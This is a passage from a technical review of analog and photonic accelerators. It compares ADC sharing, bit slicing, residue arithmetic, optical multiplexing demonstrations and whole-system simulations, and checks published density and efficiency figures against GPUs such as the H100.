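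At the same speed and energy, converters also shrank less than logic. Under Andrulis and colleagues' formula, a converter is 2.3 times smaller at 28 nm than at 65 nm, while ideal scaling would make logic 5.4 times smaller. Verhelst, Alpman and Lakdawala report in *Considerations for Cost-Efficient Calibration of Scaled ADCs* that area and power fell much faster in published designs, roughly as the cube of the transistor's gate length. They credit capacitor-based designs and digital correction of mismatched parts, so smaller transistors alone don't explain the whole trend.

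A factory limited to 28 nm can use most of these improvements. Murmann attributes the revival of SAR converters to the fast transistors of 90 nm and newer processes, which include 28 nm. On processes newer than 28 nm, lower supply voltages constrain analog circuits. *Fundamental Limits on Energy-Delay-Accuracy of In-memory Architectures in Inference Applications* (2020) reports simulations of two types of analog array. Their best signal-to-noise ratio was lower at 7 nm than at 65 nm, and at equal signal quality, both used more energy at 11 and 7 nm than at 22 nm.

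### One converter per column or one for eight

In a 256 by 256 array at 28 nm with 8-bit outputs, the weights cover 0.52 mm² if each takes 8 µm², as in the second IBM phase-change chip. Sun and colleagues' formulas give 13.4 nanoseconds for the column voltages to settle and another 5.1 nanoseconds for the conversion. The settling time is a rough estimate because they fitted its formula to arrays of digital memory cells.

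Eight columns that share a converter can take turns settling and converting. Alternatively, a small capacitor on each column can hold the settled voltage, so only the conversion has to happen eight times.

| | One ADC per column | One ADC per 8 columns | One ADC per 8 columns, with hold capacitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area of ADCs | 0.53 mm² | 0.07 mm² | 0.07 mm² |
| Area of weights and ADCs | 1.06 mm² | 0.59 mm² | 0.59 mm² |
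| Time per vector | 18.5 ns | 148 ns | 54 ns |
| Throughput | 7.1 TOPS | 0.9 TOPS | 2.4 TOPS |
| Compute density | 6.7 TOPS/mm² | 1.5 TOPS/mm² | 4.1 TOPS/mm² |

Sharing converters saves 44% of the area but reduces speed by a much larger proportion. Without hold capacitors, sharing always lowers the compute density, however large the converters are, because the computation time grows by the full sharing factor while the area shrinks by a smaller factor. The benefit of sharing is denser storage, with the shared versions holding 1.8 times as many weights per square millimetre.

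The densities in the table are optimistic because they leave out input circuits, digital logic and working memory, and are based on Sun and colleagues' small converter. With the 18,700 µm² converter from the survey formula, 256 ADCs would cover 4.8 mm², nine times the area of the weights, and the density would fall to 1.3 TOPS/mm². Sharing ADCs by using hold capacitors would help in that case, raising the density to 2.1 TOPS/mm².

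Andrulis and colleagues simulated the RAELLA accelerator with 1 to 16 converters per array. The number of converters changed the product of energy and area by up to a factor of three. Slow designs did best with few converters and fast designs with many, because each converter could then run at a more efficient speed.

In Sun and colleagues' model, enlarging the array from 32 by 32 to 1,024 by 1,024 raises energy efficiency about tenfold, because each conversion covers more MACs. But the longer sums need more output bits, so the ADCs become larger and slower, and compute density falls. Arrays that add digitally inside the memory are denser at every size in the model, mainly because their adders are faster than ADCs.

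### Making do with fewer output bits

Andrulis and colleagues compared versions of RAELLA that read sums of up to 128 values at 6 bits, 512 at 7 bits, 2,048 at 8 bits and 8,192 at 9 bits. Each added bit allows a sum four times as long, so even if it doubles the energy of a conversion, the energy per value halves. This saves energy only if the layer is large enough to fill the sum. Across all the layers of an image network, the 7-bit and 8-bit versions used the least energy.

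*Efficient In-Memory Acceleration of Sparse Block Diagonal LLMs* (2025) takes the opposite approach and shortens the sums by replacing a language model's full weight matrices with sparse ones, so 3-bit converters suffice instead of 8-bit ones. In simulation, the lower resolution cut latency and energy by a factor of 2.67, which matches the 8/3 expected if both are proportional to the number of bits. The method requires a different network, which has to be accurate enough with most of its weights removed.

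A shared exponent makes better use of the bits that remain. Demirkiran and colleagues divide each input vector by its largest entry before conversion, do the same with each row of weights, and then multiply the result by both scales. Suppose a vector's largest entry is 0.02 and the 8-bit converter covers −1 to 1. Without scaling, the vector uses about 3 of the 127 positive levels, but after scaling it can use all of them. For a 128 by 128 block of 8-bit weights, 32-bit scales for the rows add about 3% to the storage. Digital circuits also have to find the largest entry of every vector, and one unusually large entry leaves few levels for the rest. Lightmatter's processor also uses shared exponents.

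### Splitting numbers into smaller parts

Bit slicing splits each number into groups of bits, multiplies the groups separately, and shifts and adds the results digitally. With 1-bit inputs and 1-bit cells, a column of 256 rows needs only an 8-bit ADC, according to *Hardware implementation of memristor-based artificial neural networks*. An 8-bit by 8-bit multiplication then takes 8 × 8 = 64 conversions per output. By Sun and colleagues' formula, the 64 conversions together use 45 picojoules, which is about one five-millionth of the energy of a single 24-bit conversion but 64 times that of a single conversion rounded to 8 bits. Slicing therefore suits work that needs nearly exact sums, but uses more energy than necessary for networks that tolerate rounding.

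Slicing also needs more cells or more time, and it amplifies errors. Mannocci, Larelli and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving high precision in analog in-memory computing systems*, show that an error common to all slices is multiplied by the sum of the slices' place values. That sum is 1 + 2 + 4 + … = 65,535 for sixteen 1-bit slices and 1 + 256 = 257 for two 8-bit slices.

Residue arithmetic replaces each number with its remainders after division by several small numbers, called moduli. For example, to calculate 4 × 5 + 3 × 2 with the moduli 6 and 5, one array finds the sum's remainder after division by 6, which is 2, and another finds its remainder after division by 5, which is 1. The only number from 0 to 29 with those remainders is 26, so the sum is 26. The first array's converters only have to distinguish 6 values and the second array's only 5, instead of 30.

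Demirkiran and colleagues simulated this method with four moduli of 6 bits each. Every network they tested kept at least 99% of the accuracy it had with 32-bit floating-point numbers, although the largest language model had only 350 million parameters. They report that the converters use up to six orders of magnitude less energy than converters that capture every output bit, but nobody would build those for this purpose. The method needs four times as many arrays and converters as ordinary rounding to 6 bits.

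Computing with remainders is also sensitive to noise. If the second remainder in the example came out as 2 instead of 1, the answer would be 2 instead of 26. Demirkiran and colleagues calculate that a photonic version with 6-bit moduli needs up to 1 milliwatt of light at the detector, about 45 times the 22 microwatts that Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues require at 1 GHz. Demirkiran's group considers this feasible with a 10-milliwatt laser and 10 dB of loss, but the 64 by 64 mesh described earlier loses 33 dB. An additional modulus for detecting errors would reduce the light needed to about 0.1 milliwatts, but it would require another array and sometimes a repeated calculation.

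*Building next-generation deep learning hardware using photonic computing* (Demirkiran, 2024) simulates Mirage, a photonic training chip whose number format combines residues with shared exponents. At equal area, Mirage used 42.8 times less power than digital multiplier grids while matching the accuracy of 32-bit training. Because the comparison is with digital hardware, it does not show how much of the saving comes from the number format.

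### Adding up before converting

A circuit can also add several results while they are still analog and convert only the total. In *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026), the length of a voltage pulse represents each input. Charge collects throughout the pulse, and the ADC reads it once instead of once per input bit. But an 8-bit pulse can last 255 clock ticks, while sending the input bit by bit takes 8.

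Other circuits combine the columns that hold the different bits of a weight, using capacitors to give each bit its place value. Eight columns then need one conversion instead of eight, but the converter needs more bits of resolution and the added switches take up area. *PICO-RAM* describes an earlier design of this kind whose cells have twice the area of a standard six-transistor memory cell.

Adding over time is especially attractive for photonic chips because the fastest ADCs are so large and inefficient. If each detector in a 10 GHz core collects the charge from ten successive pulses, the ADCs can run at 1 GHz. According to figures from Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues, this shrinks each ADC from 0.18 to 0.06 mm² and cuts its power from 128 to 3.8 milliwatts. The ten pulses have to belong to the same sum, so the weights usually have to change with every pulse too. Heaters and phase-change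 films are too slow for that, so the time-multiplexed cores that Zhu and colleagues describe use fast modulators for both inputs and weights.

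## Laboratory demonstrations that reuse the same optical area

Multiplexing lets signals share hardware by time slot, as when one detector collects several pulses, or by wavelength or spatial path. Zhu and colleagues object to judging photonic chips by their number of components because this sharing lets one large component do the work of many. But every signal still needs hardware to put it onto the light and take it off.

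### Hardware for one matrix product

Multiplying two *N* by *N* matrices takes *N*³ MACs. The table lists the hardware counts for five optical methods. *W* is the number of vectors that pass through the core at once.

| Method | Weight cells | Fast modulators, each with a DAC | Detectors | ADC readings per tick | Ticks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, one vector at a time | *N*² | *N* | *N* | *N* | *N* |
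| Fixed weights, *W* vectors on separate wavelengths | *N*² | *WN* | *WN* | *WN* | *N*/*W* |
| Time slots, one pair of modulators | none | 2 | 1 | 1/*N* | *N*³ |
| Time slots, each input shared by *N* outputs | none | 2*N* | *N*² | *N* | *N* |
| Free space, weights on a display | *N*² pixels | *N* | *N* | *N* | *N* |

All five methods need *N*² ADC readings because the product has *N*² entries. Extra wavelengths compute the product in fewer ticks but need proportionally more modulators, detectors and converters, so they reduce only the number of weight cells. Time slots reduce the number of modulators. If *N* outputs share each input, 2*N* modulators are enough for *N*² MACs per tick, but the number of detectors rises to *N*², although each needs reading only once every *N* ticks. Zhu and colleagues likewise write that parallelism helps a whole system only if it spreads the overhead of conversion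 and data movement, rather than multiplying the number of interfaces.

### Many wavelengths through one set of weights

The 64 by 64 core with 2,000 µm² cells had a density of 2.2 TOPS/mm² at 10 GHz, counting 8 mm² of weights and 29 mm² of lasers, modulators, detectors and converters. Suppose its cells could handle four vectors at once on different wavelengths. The density of the weights alone would rise from 10 to 40 TOPS/mm². But the parts at the edge would grow to 118 mm², so the overall density would rise only to 2.6 TOPS/mm². With more and more wavelengths it approaches

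D = 2Nf/a

where *a* is the area of the parts for one input and one output. The number of wavelengths drops out, and the limit for this core is 2.8 TOPS/mm². A single light source for all the wavelengths would raise it to 3.6 if the source itself took up no area.

Crossbars also use up wavelengths quickly, so multiplexing helps less as the matrix grows. Two inputs of the same wavelength would interfere when they merged, so each entry of each vector needs its own. The phase-change tensor core that Feldmann and colleagues built in 2020 took its wavelengths from a frequency comb, a tiny ring that turns one laser beam into many evenly spaced colours. Processing four vectors at once with a 4 by 4 matrix took 16 wavelengths. The team estimates that the core could support over 200, enough for 50 vectors with a 4 by 4 matrix but only three with a 64 by 64 matrix.

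That core was an important early demonstration, but most of its tests were slow. Detecting the edges in one image took about four minutes, because the devices that set the inputs changed only about a thousand times a second. Processing four vectors at once cut the time for a similar task to about one minute. In a faster test, the core applied four small filters to pictures of handwritten digits, and electronics did the rest of the neural network's computation. The network identified 95.3% of the digits correctly, compared with 96.1% in software. The filters account for 11,664 of the network's 40,824 MACs, so the light did less than 30% of the multiplication. The published speed of 2 trillion MACs per second, or 4 TOPS at about 5 bits, is calculated from the 9 by 4 matrix, the four vectors and a modulation speed of 14 GHz, which the team reached in separate tests.

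In 2021, Xu and colleagues described another comb machine, an 11 TOPS accelerator that used 90 wavelengths. At one MAC per wavelength per tick, reaching 11 TOPS requires an input rate of about 61 GHz. *120 GOPS Photonic tensor core in thin-film lithium niobate* (Lin, Shastri and colleagues, 2024) classes the accelerator as discrete optics, meaning separate instruments joined by fibre rather than one chip. The accelerator has no meaningful compute density, but it showed that a comb can supply enough wavelengths for fast computing.

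*Fully multiplexed photonic tensor computing* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes FieldCore, a chip that takes multiplexing much further. Its matrix is only 4 by 4, but each weight acts on several wavelengths and on two guided modes, which are different patterns of light across a waveguide. Each wavelength can also carry up to 100 radio-frequency subcarriers. The main tests used two groups of wavelengths, two modes and 50 subcarriers, giving 200 channels. FieldCore applied four small filters, and digital software did the rest of the processing. The combined system recognised handwritten digits with 93.8% accuracy, compared with 95.0% for an all-digital network, and identified faults in bearings from their vibrations with 95.1% accuracy.

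The test had far less input and output hardware than a working processor would need. Four modulators supplied all the inputs, but 16 would have been needed to supply independent data for every wavelength group and mode. One mode carried a copy of the other's signals, delayed by a kilometre of fibre. A single receiver read the outputs one at a time.

FieldCore's advertised 69 TOPS at about 5 bits is a projection. In *Supplementary Information for Fully multiplexed photonic tensor computing*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues assume 36 wavelengths and an input rate of 120 GHz. They tested that rate on a separate circuit with two weights. In the 200-channel digit test, the 50 subcarriers were spaced 0.25 GHz apart, from 1 to 13.25 GHz. That spacing limits the whole chip to about 1.6 TOPS. Subcarriers add channels but no throughput, because they divide bandwidth that one faster signal could fill. The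 36 wavelengths are enough for nine vectors only because the matrix is so small, and with a 16 by 16 matrix they would be enough for two.

Such papers also define bits of precision differently. Sun, Zhao and colleagues take the base-2 logarithm of the output range divided by the standard deviation of the error. At 5 bits, the typical error is therefore 3% of the range, while rounding to 5 bits on a digital chip causes an error of only 0.9%. Feldmann and colleagues also report 5 bits, but their measured error of 0.8% would be 7 bits by the newer definition from Sun, Zhao and colleagues, although they measured it at low speed.

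### Streaming both matrices through the same modulators

The time-multiplexed cores mentioned earlier stream their weights as well as their inputs, instead of giving each weight its own cell. Lithium niobate modulators are long, but they are fast enough to stream both. In Lin and colleagues' core, light passes through two modulators in a row. One encodes an input and the other a weight, so the light that emerges is proportional to their product. A detector accumulates charge from successive products, and an ADC reads the total at the end.

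The core multiplied vectors of 131,072 entries at 60 GHz with 6-bit precision. A crossbar would require 131,072 wavelengths for vectors of that length. A network trained on the device recognised digits with 91.8% accuracy, compared with 92% on an ordinary processor. But the core performs only one multiply-accumulate operation per clock cycle, or 0.12 TOPS, and an H100 is about 16,500 times as fast. Each of the two modulators is 1 centimetre long, and an external laboratory instrument generated their signals.

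Sharing each input among many outputs makes better use of the modulators. In *Hypermultiplexed Integrated-Photonics-based Tensor Optical Processor*, Ou, Xue and colleagues (2024) combine seven small lasers of different colours with seven lithium niobate modulators. The lasers carry the inputs, and each modulator applies its weight to all seven colours at once. The fourteen devices perform 49 MACs per tick, and 49 pairs of detectors collect the results. At 10 GHz, that would be 0.98 TOPS at 5 to 6 bits. The team had too few electronic drivers to run all the devices at once, so its multichannel tests used two lasers and two modulators at 0.1 GHz, for a combined 0.0008 TOPS. By moving the drivers from device to device, the team ran a letter-recognition network with 405,000 weights, which was right 93.1% of the time, compared with 93.4% in software.

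*Homodyne Photonic Tensor Processor exceeds 1,000-TOPS* (Zhou, Xue and colleagues, 2026), from an overlapping group, describes the largest design of this type, which multiplies at the detectors. Two beams of the same colour, one carrying an input and the other a weight, interfere at a pair of detectors, and the difference between the two detector signals is proportional to the product of the beams' amplitudes. One chip holds 256 by 256 of these units, each smaller than 0.0064 mm², and is connected to a separate lithium niobate chip with 64 modulators.

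In *Large-Scale Photonic Homodyne Tensor Processor*, Hamerly reports that every component worked across 256 by 100 detector channels. The throughput of 1,000 to 6,000 TOPS at 6 bits assumes that all 25,600 channels run together at 20 to 128 GHz, and Hamerly calls the lower figure "potential". The parallel tests used 8 by 8 channels at 120 GHz, or about 15 TOPS at up to 7 bits. That is still about 10 times what FieldCore could have reached in its 200-channel test. The group also used the system with a language model of half a billion parameters and reports that the output text was accurate.

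Time slots save much of the readout hardware here. If each detector adds up 1,000 products at 20 GHz before a reading, the 25,600 channels together need 512 ADCs running at 1 GHz, which would take up about 31 mm² by the areas given earlier. The modulators are a bigger problem. The 25,600 units cover 164 mm², which gives 6.3 TOPS/mm² at 20 GHz, but they need 356 modulators. At the 8 mm² per modulator in Ou and colleagues' chip, these would cover 2,850 mm² and reduce the density to about 0.3 TOPS/mm². With the 2 mm² modulators that Ou and colleagues expect in future, the density would be 1.2 TOPS/mm². Running at 128 GHz would raise both densities more than sixfold, if the electronics could run that fast.

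Streaming the weights also adds data traffic that fixed weights avoid. At one byte per value, 356 modulators running at 20 GHz take in 7 terabytes of data per second. But streaming lets the chip multiply any two matrices, including those in the attention step of a language model.

### Lenses, displays and stacked chips

Light can travel in three dimensions, so no waveguides have to cross. One lens can spread each of *N* inputs across a row of an *N* by *N* display, whose pixels hold the weights, and another can gather the light from each column onto a detector. Microsoft's analog optical computer, which the company described in 2025, uses an array of tiny LEDs, a display and an array of photodetectors in this way. Analog electronics feed the results back to the LEDs without digital conversion, and the loop repeats until it settles on an answer. The 2025 version handled a 16 by 16 matrix,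 or 256 weights.

For a machine like this, chip area alone is a poor measure of size. A display with 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, each 8 micrometres wide, would perform 2,000 TOPS if its inputs ran at 1 GHz. That is about as much as an H100, from 64 mm² of display. The parts for 1,000 inputs and outputs would add about 330 mm², lowering the density from 31 to 5 TOPS/mm². If the lenses needed a space of 10 by 5 by 5 centimetres, the optics would fill a quarter of a litre. The 758 copies needed for the small reference cluster would fill 190 litres, less than many refrigerators, so volume alone would not rule them out.

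Changing the weights is harder because liquid-crystal displays take milliseconds to switch, and this machine could process a million vectors in one millisecond. It would have to use each set of weights for much longer than the display takes to switch, or it would be idle most of the time. The lenses would also have to keep a million pixels aligned with their detectors despite heat and vibration.

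*Direct tensor processing with coherent light* (2025) multiplies two whole matrices in a single pass of light. Both matrices must be present at once, so the method needs about 2*N*² input values and *N*² detector pixels. New inputs can arrive only as fast as the input devices change. With 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, a single pass would perform 2 billion operations, but a display that changes a thousand times a second would limit the total to 2 TOPS. Optics & Photonics News reports in *Single shot tensor computing at light speed* that the researchers plan to move the method onto photonic chips.

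HyPec, a Chinese machine announced in November 2026, guides light in three dimensions without lenses. *Фотонный процессор из 12 чипов достиг скорости 311 трлн операций сложения* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes eight lithium niobate chips joined by four glass blocks containing laser-written waveguides at different depths. The machine tests proposed solutions to graph problems, such as finding the smallest set of points in a network that touches every connecting line. The 12-chip version tests 10 billion proposals a second on a graph of 40 points and 80 lines, which the researchers count as 311.6 trillion additions a second.

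HyPec performs about 31,000 additions per proposal. A digital computer can check whether a set of points touches all 80 lines with 80 simple tests, so the number of additions is a poor measure of useful speed. According to Darth Sahara, ordinary processors, GPUs and a specialised solver were faster in some comparisons. The optical paths fix the graph, and electronics generate the proposals and choose among the results. HyPec shows that many photonic chips can work together, but it does not multiply matrices of adjustable weights, and its additions are not comparable with TOPS.

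Counting only HyPec's modulators leaves out almost all of the machine's power use. The modulators draw 0.072 watts. With light sources, amplifiers, drivers, control electronics and readout included, the machine performs 0.876 trillion additions per second per watt, which implies a total of about 356 watts, or about 5,000 times what the modulators draw.

### Weights fixed in the factory

Diffractive chips shrink the weights the most. A pattern of slots or patches in the chip scatters the incoming light, and the scattered waves combine at the outputs in fixed proportions. The pattern needs no heaters, electrical contacts or power, so its elements can be about as small as the wavelength allows. Designers find the pattern by inverse design.

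The disadvantage is that the weights are permanent. A new version of a neural network needs a new chip, and a machine that runs a large model would need a different pattern for each of the model's matrices. *Diffractive tensorized unit for million-TOPS general-purpose computing* (2026), an article from the photonic-chip company Lightelligence, names lack of reconfigurability and limited scalability as long-standing problems of diffractive computing. It summarises a Tsinghua University design that aims to solve both. Any mechanism that makes the weights adjustable takes up space, either in the pattern itself or in modulators around it.

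Fixed weights would not solve the density problem even for a model that never changed. If the 64 by 64 matrix at 10 GHz took up no area, the lasers, modulators, detectors and converters would still limit the chip to 2.8 TOPS/mm². Unlimited wavelengths would give the same limit, because they also remove the area of the weights from the calculation. Larger matrices would raise the limit in proportion to *N*, provided enough light reached the detectors.

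### What the published densities count

Sun, Zhao and colleagues list integrated photonic processors with densities from 0.0175 to 34 TOPS/mm², a factor of about 1,900. *High-integrated photonic tensor core utilizing high-dimensional lightwave and microwave multidomain multiplexing* (Meng and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest density, for a core that uses a single microring with several wavelengths and microwave frequencies. The core's throughput is only 0.245 TOPS, so the density implies an area of 0.007 mm², a square about 85 micrometres on a side. Matching the H100's throughput would take about 8,000 such cores, plus the lasers and electronics not counted in that area.

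| Demonstration | Published density | Area counted | Main parts left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase-change core | 1.2 TOPS/mm² | Weight cells | Comb source, multiplexers, modulators, detectors, converters |
| FieldCore | 10.5 TOPS/mm² | Photonic chip | Light source, modulators, receivers, converters |
| Ou and colleagues | 0.0175 TOPS/mm² | Lithium niobate modulators | Lasers, detectors, converters |
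| Meng and colleagues | 34 TOPS/mm² | Equivalent to 0.007 mm² | Lasers and surrounding electronics |

FieldCore's projected density falls to 2.1 TOPS/mm² with its transmitters and receivers included. Reaching the projected 69 TOPS would take 72 of each. At the areas given earlier for 10 GHz parts, their modulators, detectors, amplifiers and converters would cover 26 mm², four times the area of the photonic chip. Converters for 120 GHz would be larger still. Projected efficiency falls even more, from 136 TOPS per watt for the core alone to 1.35 with the light source, transmitters and receivers, which together draw 51 watts. That figure excludes the converters' power and is still less than half the H100's 2.8 TOPS per watt at 8 bits.

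Ou and colleagues' density looks poor beside the others mainly because they count the largest parts. Their projection of 10 TOPS/mm² assumes 1,000 wavelengths and modulators a quarter of the present size, but it leaves out the detectors. With 1,000 modulators, there would be a million detectors. At 0.01 mm² each, they would cover 10,000 mm² and reduce the density to about 1.7 TOPS/mm². Slow detectors like those in a camera could be much smaller, so the density depends heavily on detector size.

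Feldmann and colleagues project 420 TOPS/mm² for each vector from cells 30 micrometres on a side, but at their speed of 12 GHz, cells of that size would give only 27 TOPS/mm² per vector. Reaching 420 would take about 16 vectors at once. The cells in the measured core are about 0.1 mm² each, over 100 times as large as the projected ones. That core's energy efficiency, including estimates for modulators and ADCs, was 0.4 TOPS per watt at 5 bits.

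The equipment around a photonic core can be far larger than the core. Precision with Light, a newsletter, describes a newer crossbar processor by Heidelberg University and the comb maker Enlightra that occupies a standard 19-inch rack unit. This packaging makes the whole system easier to test outside an optics laboratory. A density calculated from the core's area alone would exclude the rest of the equipment in the unit.

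These experiments show that optical multiplication works at tens of gigahertz with errors of a few percent or less, and that small networks tolerate those errors. They provide much less evidence that a large core can run at full speed. Lin and colleagues' core reached its advertised throughput, but it has only one channel. In the larger designs, the teams tested speed, matrix size and channel count separately or read the channels in turn, then multiplied the results together. Running everything at once would add heat, electrical interference and crosstalk between channels, and would require converters and memory fast enough to supply every modulator.

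## Simulations that count the whole system

Researchers can use system simulations to estimate how a large photonic machine would perform before anyone builds one. They start with the measured or assumed properties of each part, then add up the area, power and delay of everything the core needs, including lasers, modulator drivers, converters and memory. The more complete simulators also model how the parts are arranged on the chip and how long the core spends waiting for data.

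These additions can reduce an advantage by a factor of ten or more. *Prospects and applications of photonic neural networks* (2021) describes a simulated 4-bit photonic core that performs 100 to 1,000 times as many operations per joule as an electronic one if its data arrive as light. With electrical data, which is what computers store, it performs about 10 times as many. *ChatGPT at the Speed of Light* (Hsueh, Fainman and Lin, 2023) notes that most published photonic figures also omit the circuits and packaging that connect separate photonic and electronic chips.

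### Upper bounds for three designs

Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues simulated three types of photonic core made from the cells, lasers, converters and other parts described earlier, with 8-bit inputs and outputs and roughly 4-bit weights. They assumed ideal passive parts and left out digital memory and logic.

| Design | Compute density | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Microring bank | up to 0.5 TOPS/mm² | up to 15 TOPS per watt |
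| Crossbar | up to 2 TOPS/mm² | up to 0.4 TOPS per watt |
| MZI mesh | up to 10 TOPS/mm² | up to 10 TOPS per watt |
| H100, for comparison | 2.4 TOPS/mm² | 2.8 TOPS per watt |

The two bounds in each row apply to different cores. A 100 by 100 microring bank at 1 GHz performs 20 TOPS on about 42 mm², which gives the bound of 0.5 TOPS/mm². But its converters and amplifiers draw 3.8 watts, so it cannot exceed about 5 TOPS per watt even if the light took no power. Reaching 15 TOPS per watt would take a larger matrix or a faster clock, and the rings do not have enough bandwidth for either. By the same formulas, a phase-change crossbar is most efficient at only about 10 by 10, where its density is 0.4 TOPS/mm².

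Reaching the mesh figures, like the 800 by 800 maximum size, would require much better splitters than the study assumes. At 10 GHz, a density of 10 TOPS/mm² requires about 420 rows of phase-change cells, whose splitters alone would lose 126 dB. The largest heater-tuned mesh that 100-milliwatt lasers can supply at 10 GHz reaches 2.3 TOPS/mm². A phase-change mesh is most efficient at a size of about 30 by 30, where it reaches about 1.8 TOPS per watt.

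Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues conclude that high-throughput computing is still a significant challenge for photonics, and suggest using photonics only for selected tasks. In their demonstration, a photonic multiplier handled the first layer of an image network, and an electronic phase-change chip handled the rest. The first layer applies a few small filters many times. The combination was 97.7% accurate, about one percentage point below a digital computer.

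### Three cores on the same task

Zhu and colleagues use a simulator called SimPhony, which also accounts for memory traffic and layout. It converts a neural network layer into matrix multiplications, schedules them on the core, calculates the laser power from the optical losses, and adds up the energy every part uses.

The simulations compared an MZI mesh, a microring bank and a time-multiplexed crossbar, which uses fast modulators for both inputs and weights. Each system had eight cores of the standard test size mentioned earlier (8 by 8, 12 wavelengths, 5 GHz, 8 bits), for a peak of up to 61 TOPS.

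The crossbar was near Nvidia's A100 on density and efficiency combined, and ahead of the newer B200, a Blackwell GPU, on energy efficiency. Nvidia rates the A100, which dates from 2020, at 624 TOPS for 8-bit work from an 826 mm² die at up to 400 watts, or 0.76 TOPS/mm² and 1.6 TOPS per watt. The A100's density is less than a third of the H100's, so the crossbar's result is much more impressive for energy than for area. Blackwell GPUs reach roughly 4 to 5 TOPS per watt, but Rubin has since raised that to 8 to 10.

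The test was also very small. It multiplied four vectors by a 512 by 1,024 matrix, which takes 2.1 million MACs and about 70 nanoseconds at peak speed. At 8 bits the whole matrix fits in half a megabyte, so the test is weak evidence about supplying data for a large language model.

The other two designs lost much of their efficiency to converters, data movement and programming. Microring banks also have a problem with negative numbers, because they represent numbers by the intensity of light, which cannot be negative. They may have to split inputs and weights into positive and negative parts, which can turn one multiplication into four. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this takes two to four times as much hardware and energy.

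Larger cores and more wavelengths improved efficiency in the simulations because they spread the fixed power use over more computation. Increasing the clock speed helped less and less because the drivers and readout circuits used more power at higher speeds.

### Why a mesh cannot keep up with attention

In a language model, attention determines how much each token, a word or part of a word, draws on the others. The model computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for every earlier one, then multiplies the query by the matrix of keys. The keys depend on the text, so nobody can prepare this matrix in advance.

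An MZI mesh needs that preparation because its phase settings come from breaking the matrix down into rotations and stretches, and changing one entry generally affects many settings. Zhu and colleagues report that calculating the settings for a 12 by 12 matrix takes about 1.5 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, which would leave a 5 GHz core idle for 7.5 million clock cycles. The phase shifters then need another 10 nanoseconds to 10 microseconds to change. Zhu and colleagues therefore left the mesh out of their attention test. A microring bank can at least write each weight separately, so a new token requires only one new column.

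The share of the work affected depends on the length of the text. In a standard transformer, the type of network behind most language models, each layer has fixed matrices with about 12*d*² weights, where *d* is the length of the vectors. Generating a token after *n* earlier ones takes about 12*d*² MACs with these weights and about 2*nd* for attention. If *d* is 8,000, attention accounts for 2% of the MACs at 1,000 tokens and half of them at 48,000. A digital processor could handle the attention alongside a mesh for short texts, but it would have to perform most of the MACs for long ones.

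Hsueh and colleagues propose rearranging the calculation. If *X* holds the token vectors, and *W_Q* and *W_K* are the fixed weights that produce queries and keys, the attention scores before scaling are

(*XW_Q*)(*XW_K*)ᵀ = *X*(*W_QW_K*ᵀ)*X*ᵀ

The merged matrix in the middle is fixed, so a computer can calculate it once. Light can then pass through both remaining multiplications without conversion in between. The design uses microrings on a 45 nm process that puts optics and electronics on one chip. It still has to load *X*ᵀ for every text, and the merged matrix can be much larger than the two it replaces. With vectors of 512 numbers and queries of 64, the merged matrix has 262,144 weights instead of 65,536.

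### The precision wall

In SimPhony's simulations, efficiency falls sharply as the number of bits rises, an effect Zhu and colleagues call the precision wall. In their formulas, converter and laser power double with each added bit, so going from 8 to 12 bits multiplies both by 16 without any gain in speed. The size of a digital multiplier grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so the same step makes it only about 2.25 times as large.

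Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LightMat-HP*, try to get around the limit on analog precision with bit slicing. They first tested single multiplications with commercial modulators and found an average error of 7.8% at 3 bits and 16% at 7 bits. The errors were mostly random and partly cancelled in long sums, and sums built from 5-bit slices came within 0.75% of the correct result. LightMat-HP therefore splits each 10-bit number into two 5-bit slices, so every product takes four optical multiplications.

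The full-size version exists only in simulation. It has 100 units with four modulators each, and its converters run at 97 GHz, 24 times as fast as those in the prototype. The area figures for the electronics are based on a 7 nm process.

| Part | Area | Share of area | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| DACs | 431 mm² | 36% | 53 W |
| Modulators | 345 mm² | 29% | counted under DACs and lasers |
| ADCs | 232 mm² | 20% | 33 W |
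| Memory | 90 mm² | 8% | 15 W |
| Digital logic and control | 82 mm² | 7% | 47 W |
| Lasers and detectors | 0.2 mm² | under 0.1% | 22 W |
| Total | about 1,180 mm² | | 170 W |

The converters take up more than half the area and use half the power. Each modulator covers 0.86 mm², about 20 times the area that Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues assume.

LightMat-HP performs 6.65 trillion operations per second (TOPS) on 1,024 by 1,024 matrices, about a third of its theoretical peak. Its compute density at that speed is 0.0056 TOPS/mm² with 10-bit numbers. An H100 using 16-bit floating-point numbers, which have 11 significant bits, has over 200 times the compute density. Gong and colleagues compare LightMat-HP with the RTX 3060, a gaming GPU much weaker than the H100. They find that LightMat-HP is faster, especially on small matrices, and has similar energy efficiency on large ones.

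Smaller parts alone would not close the gap. With the 10 GHz converter and modulator areas from Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues, the system would shrink to about 280 mm², but its density would still be only 0.024 TOPS/mm². This is mainly because LightMat-HP adds products electronically to keep noise from building up, so every 5-bit product needs its own ADC reading. A conventional photonic core adds dozens of products before each reading.

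### ADEPT

An earlier study, by a team that included several Lightmatter employees, found a much larger benefit. In *An Electro-Photonic System for Accelerating Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Demirkiran, Eris and colleagues simulated ADEPT, a 128 by 128 MZI mesh at 10 GHz with 8-bit outputs. Their model includes 400 megabytes of on-chip memory, converters, off-chip memory and digital circuits for everything except matrix multiplication. The electronics use a 22 nm process and the optics a 90 nm one.

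The simulations compared ADEPT with a systolic array, a grid of digital multipliers that pass data to their neighbours. Ten 1 GHz arrays on the same 22 nm process matched the peak speed of ADEPT's photonic mesh. The table shows how many times more inferences per watt ADEPT delivered.

| Network | Core alone | Whole system |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (images) | up to 9.87 | 4.89 |
| BERT-large (text) | up to 9.32 | 3.24 |
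| RNN-T (speech) | up to 7.69 | 9.06 |

Counting the whole system cut the advantage by half or more for images and text. The speech result rose, but the columns are not strictly comparable because the system test processed fewer inputs at once. The lasers, interferometers and modulators used only 10 to 35% of the system's power.

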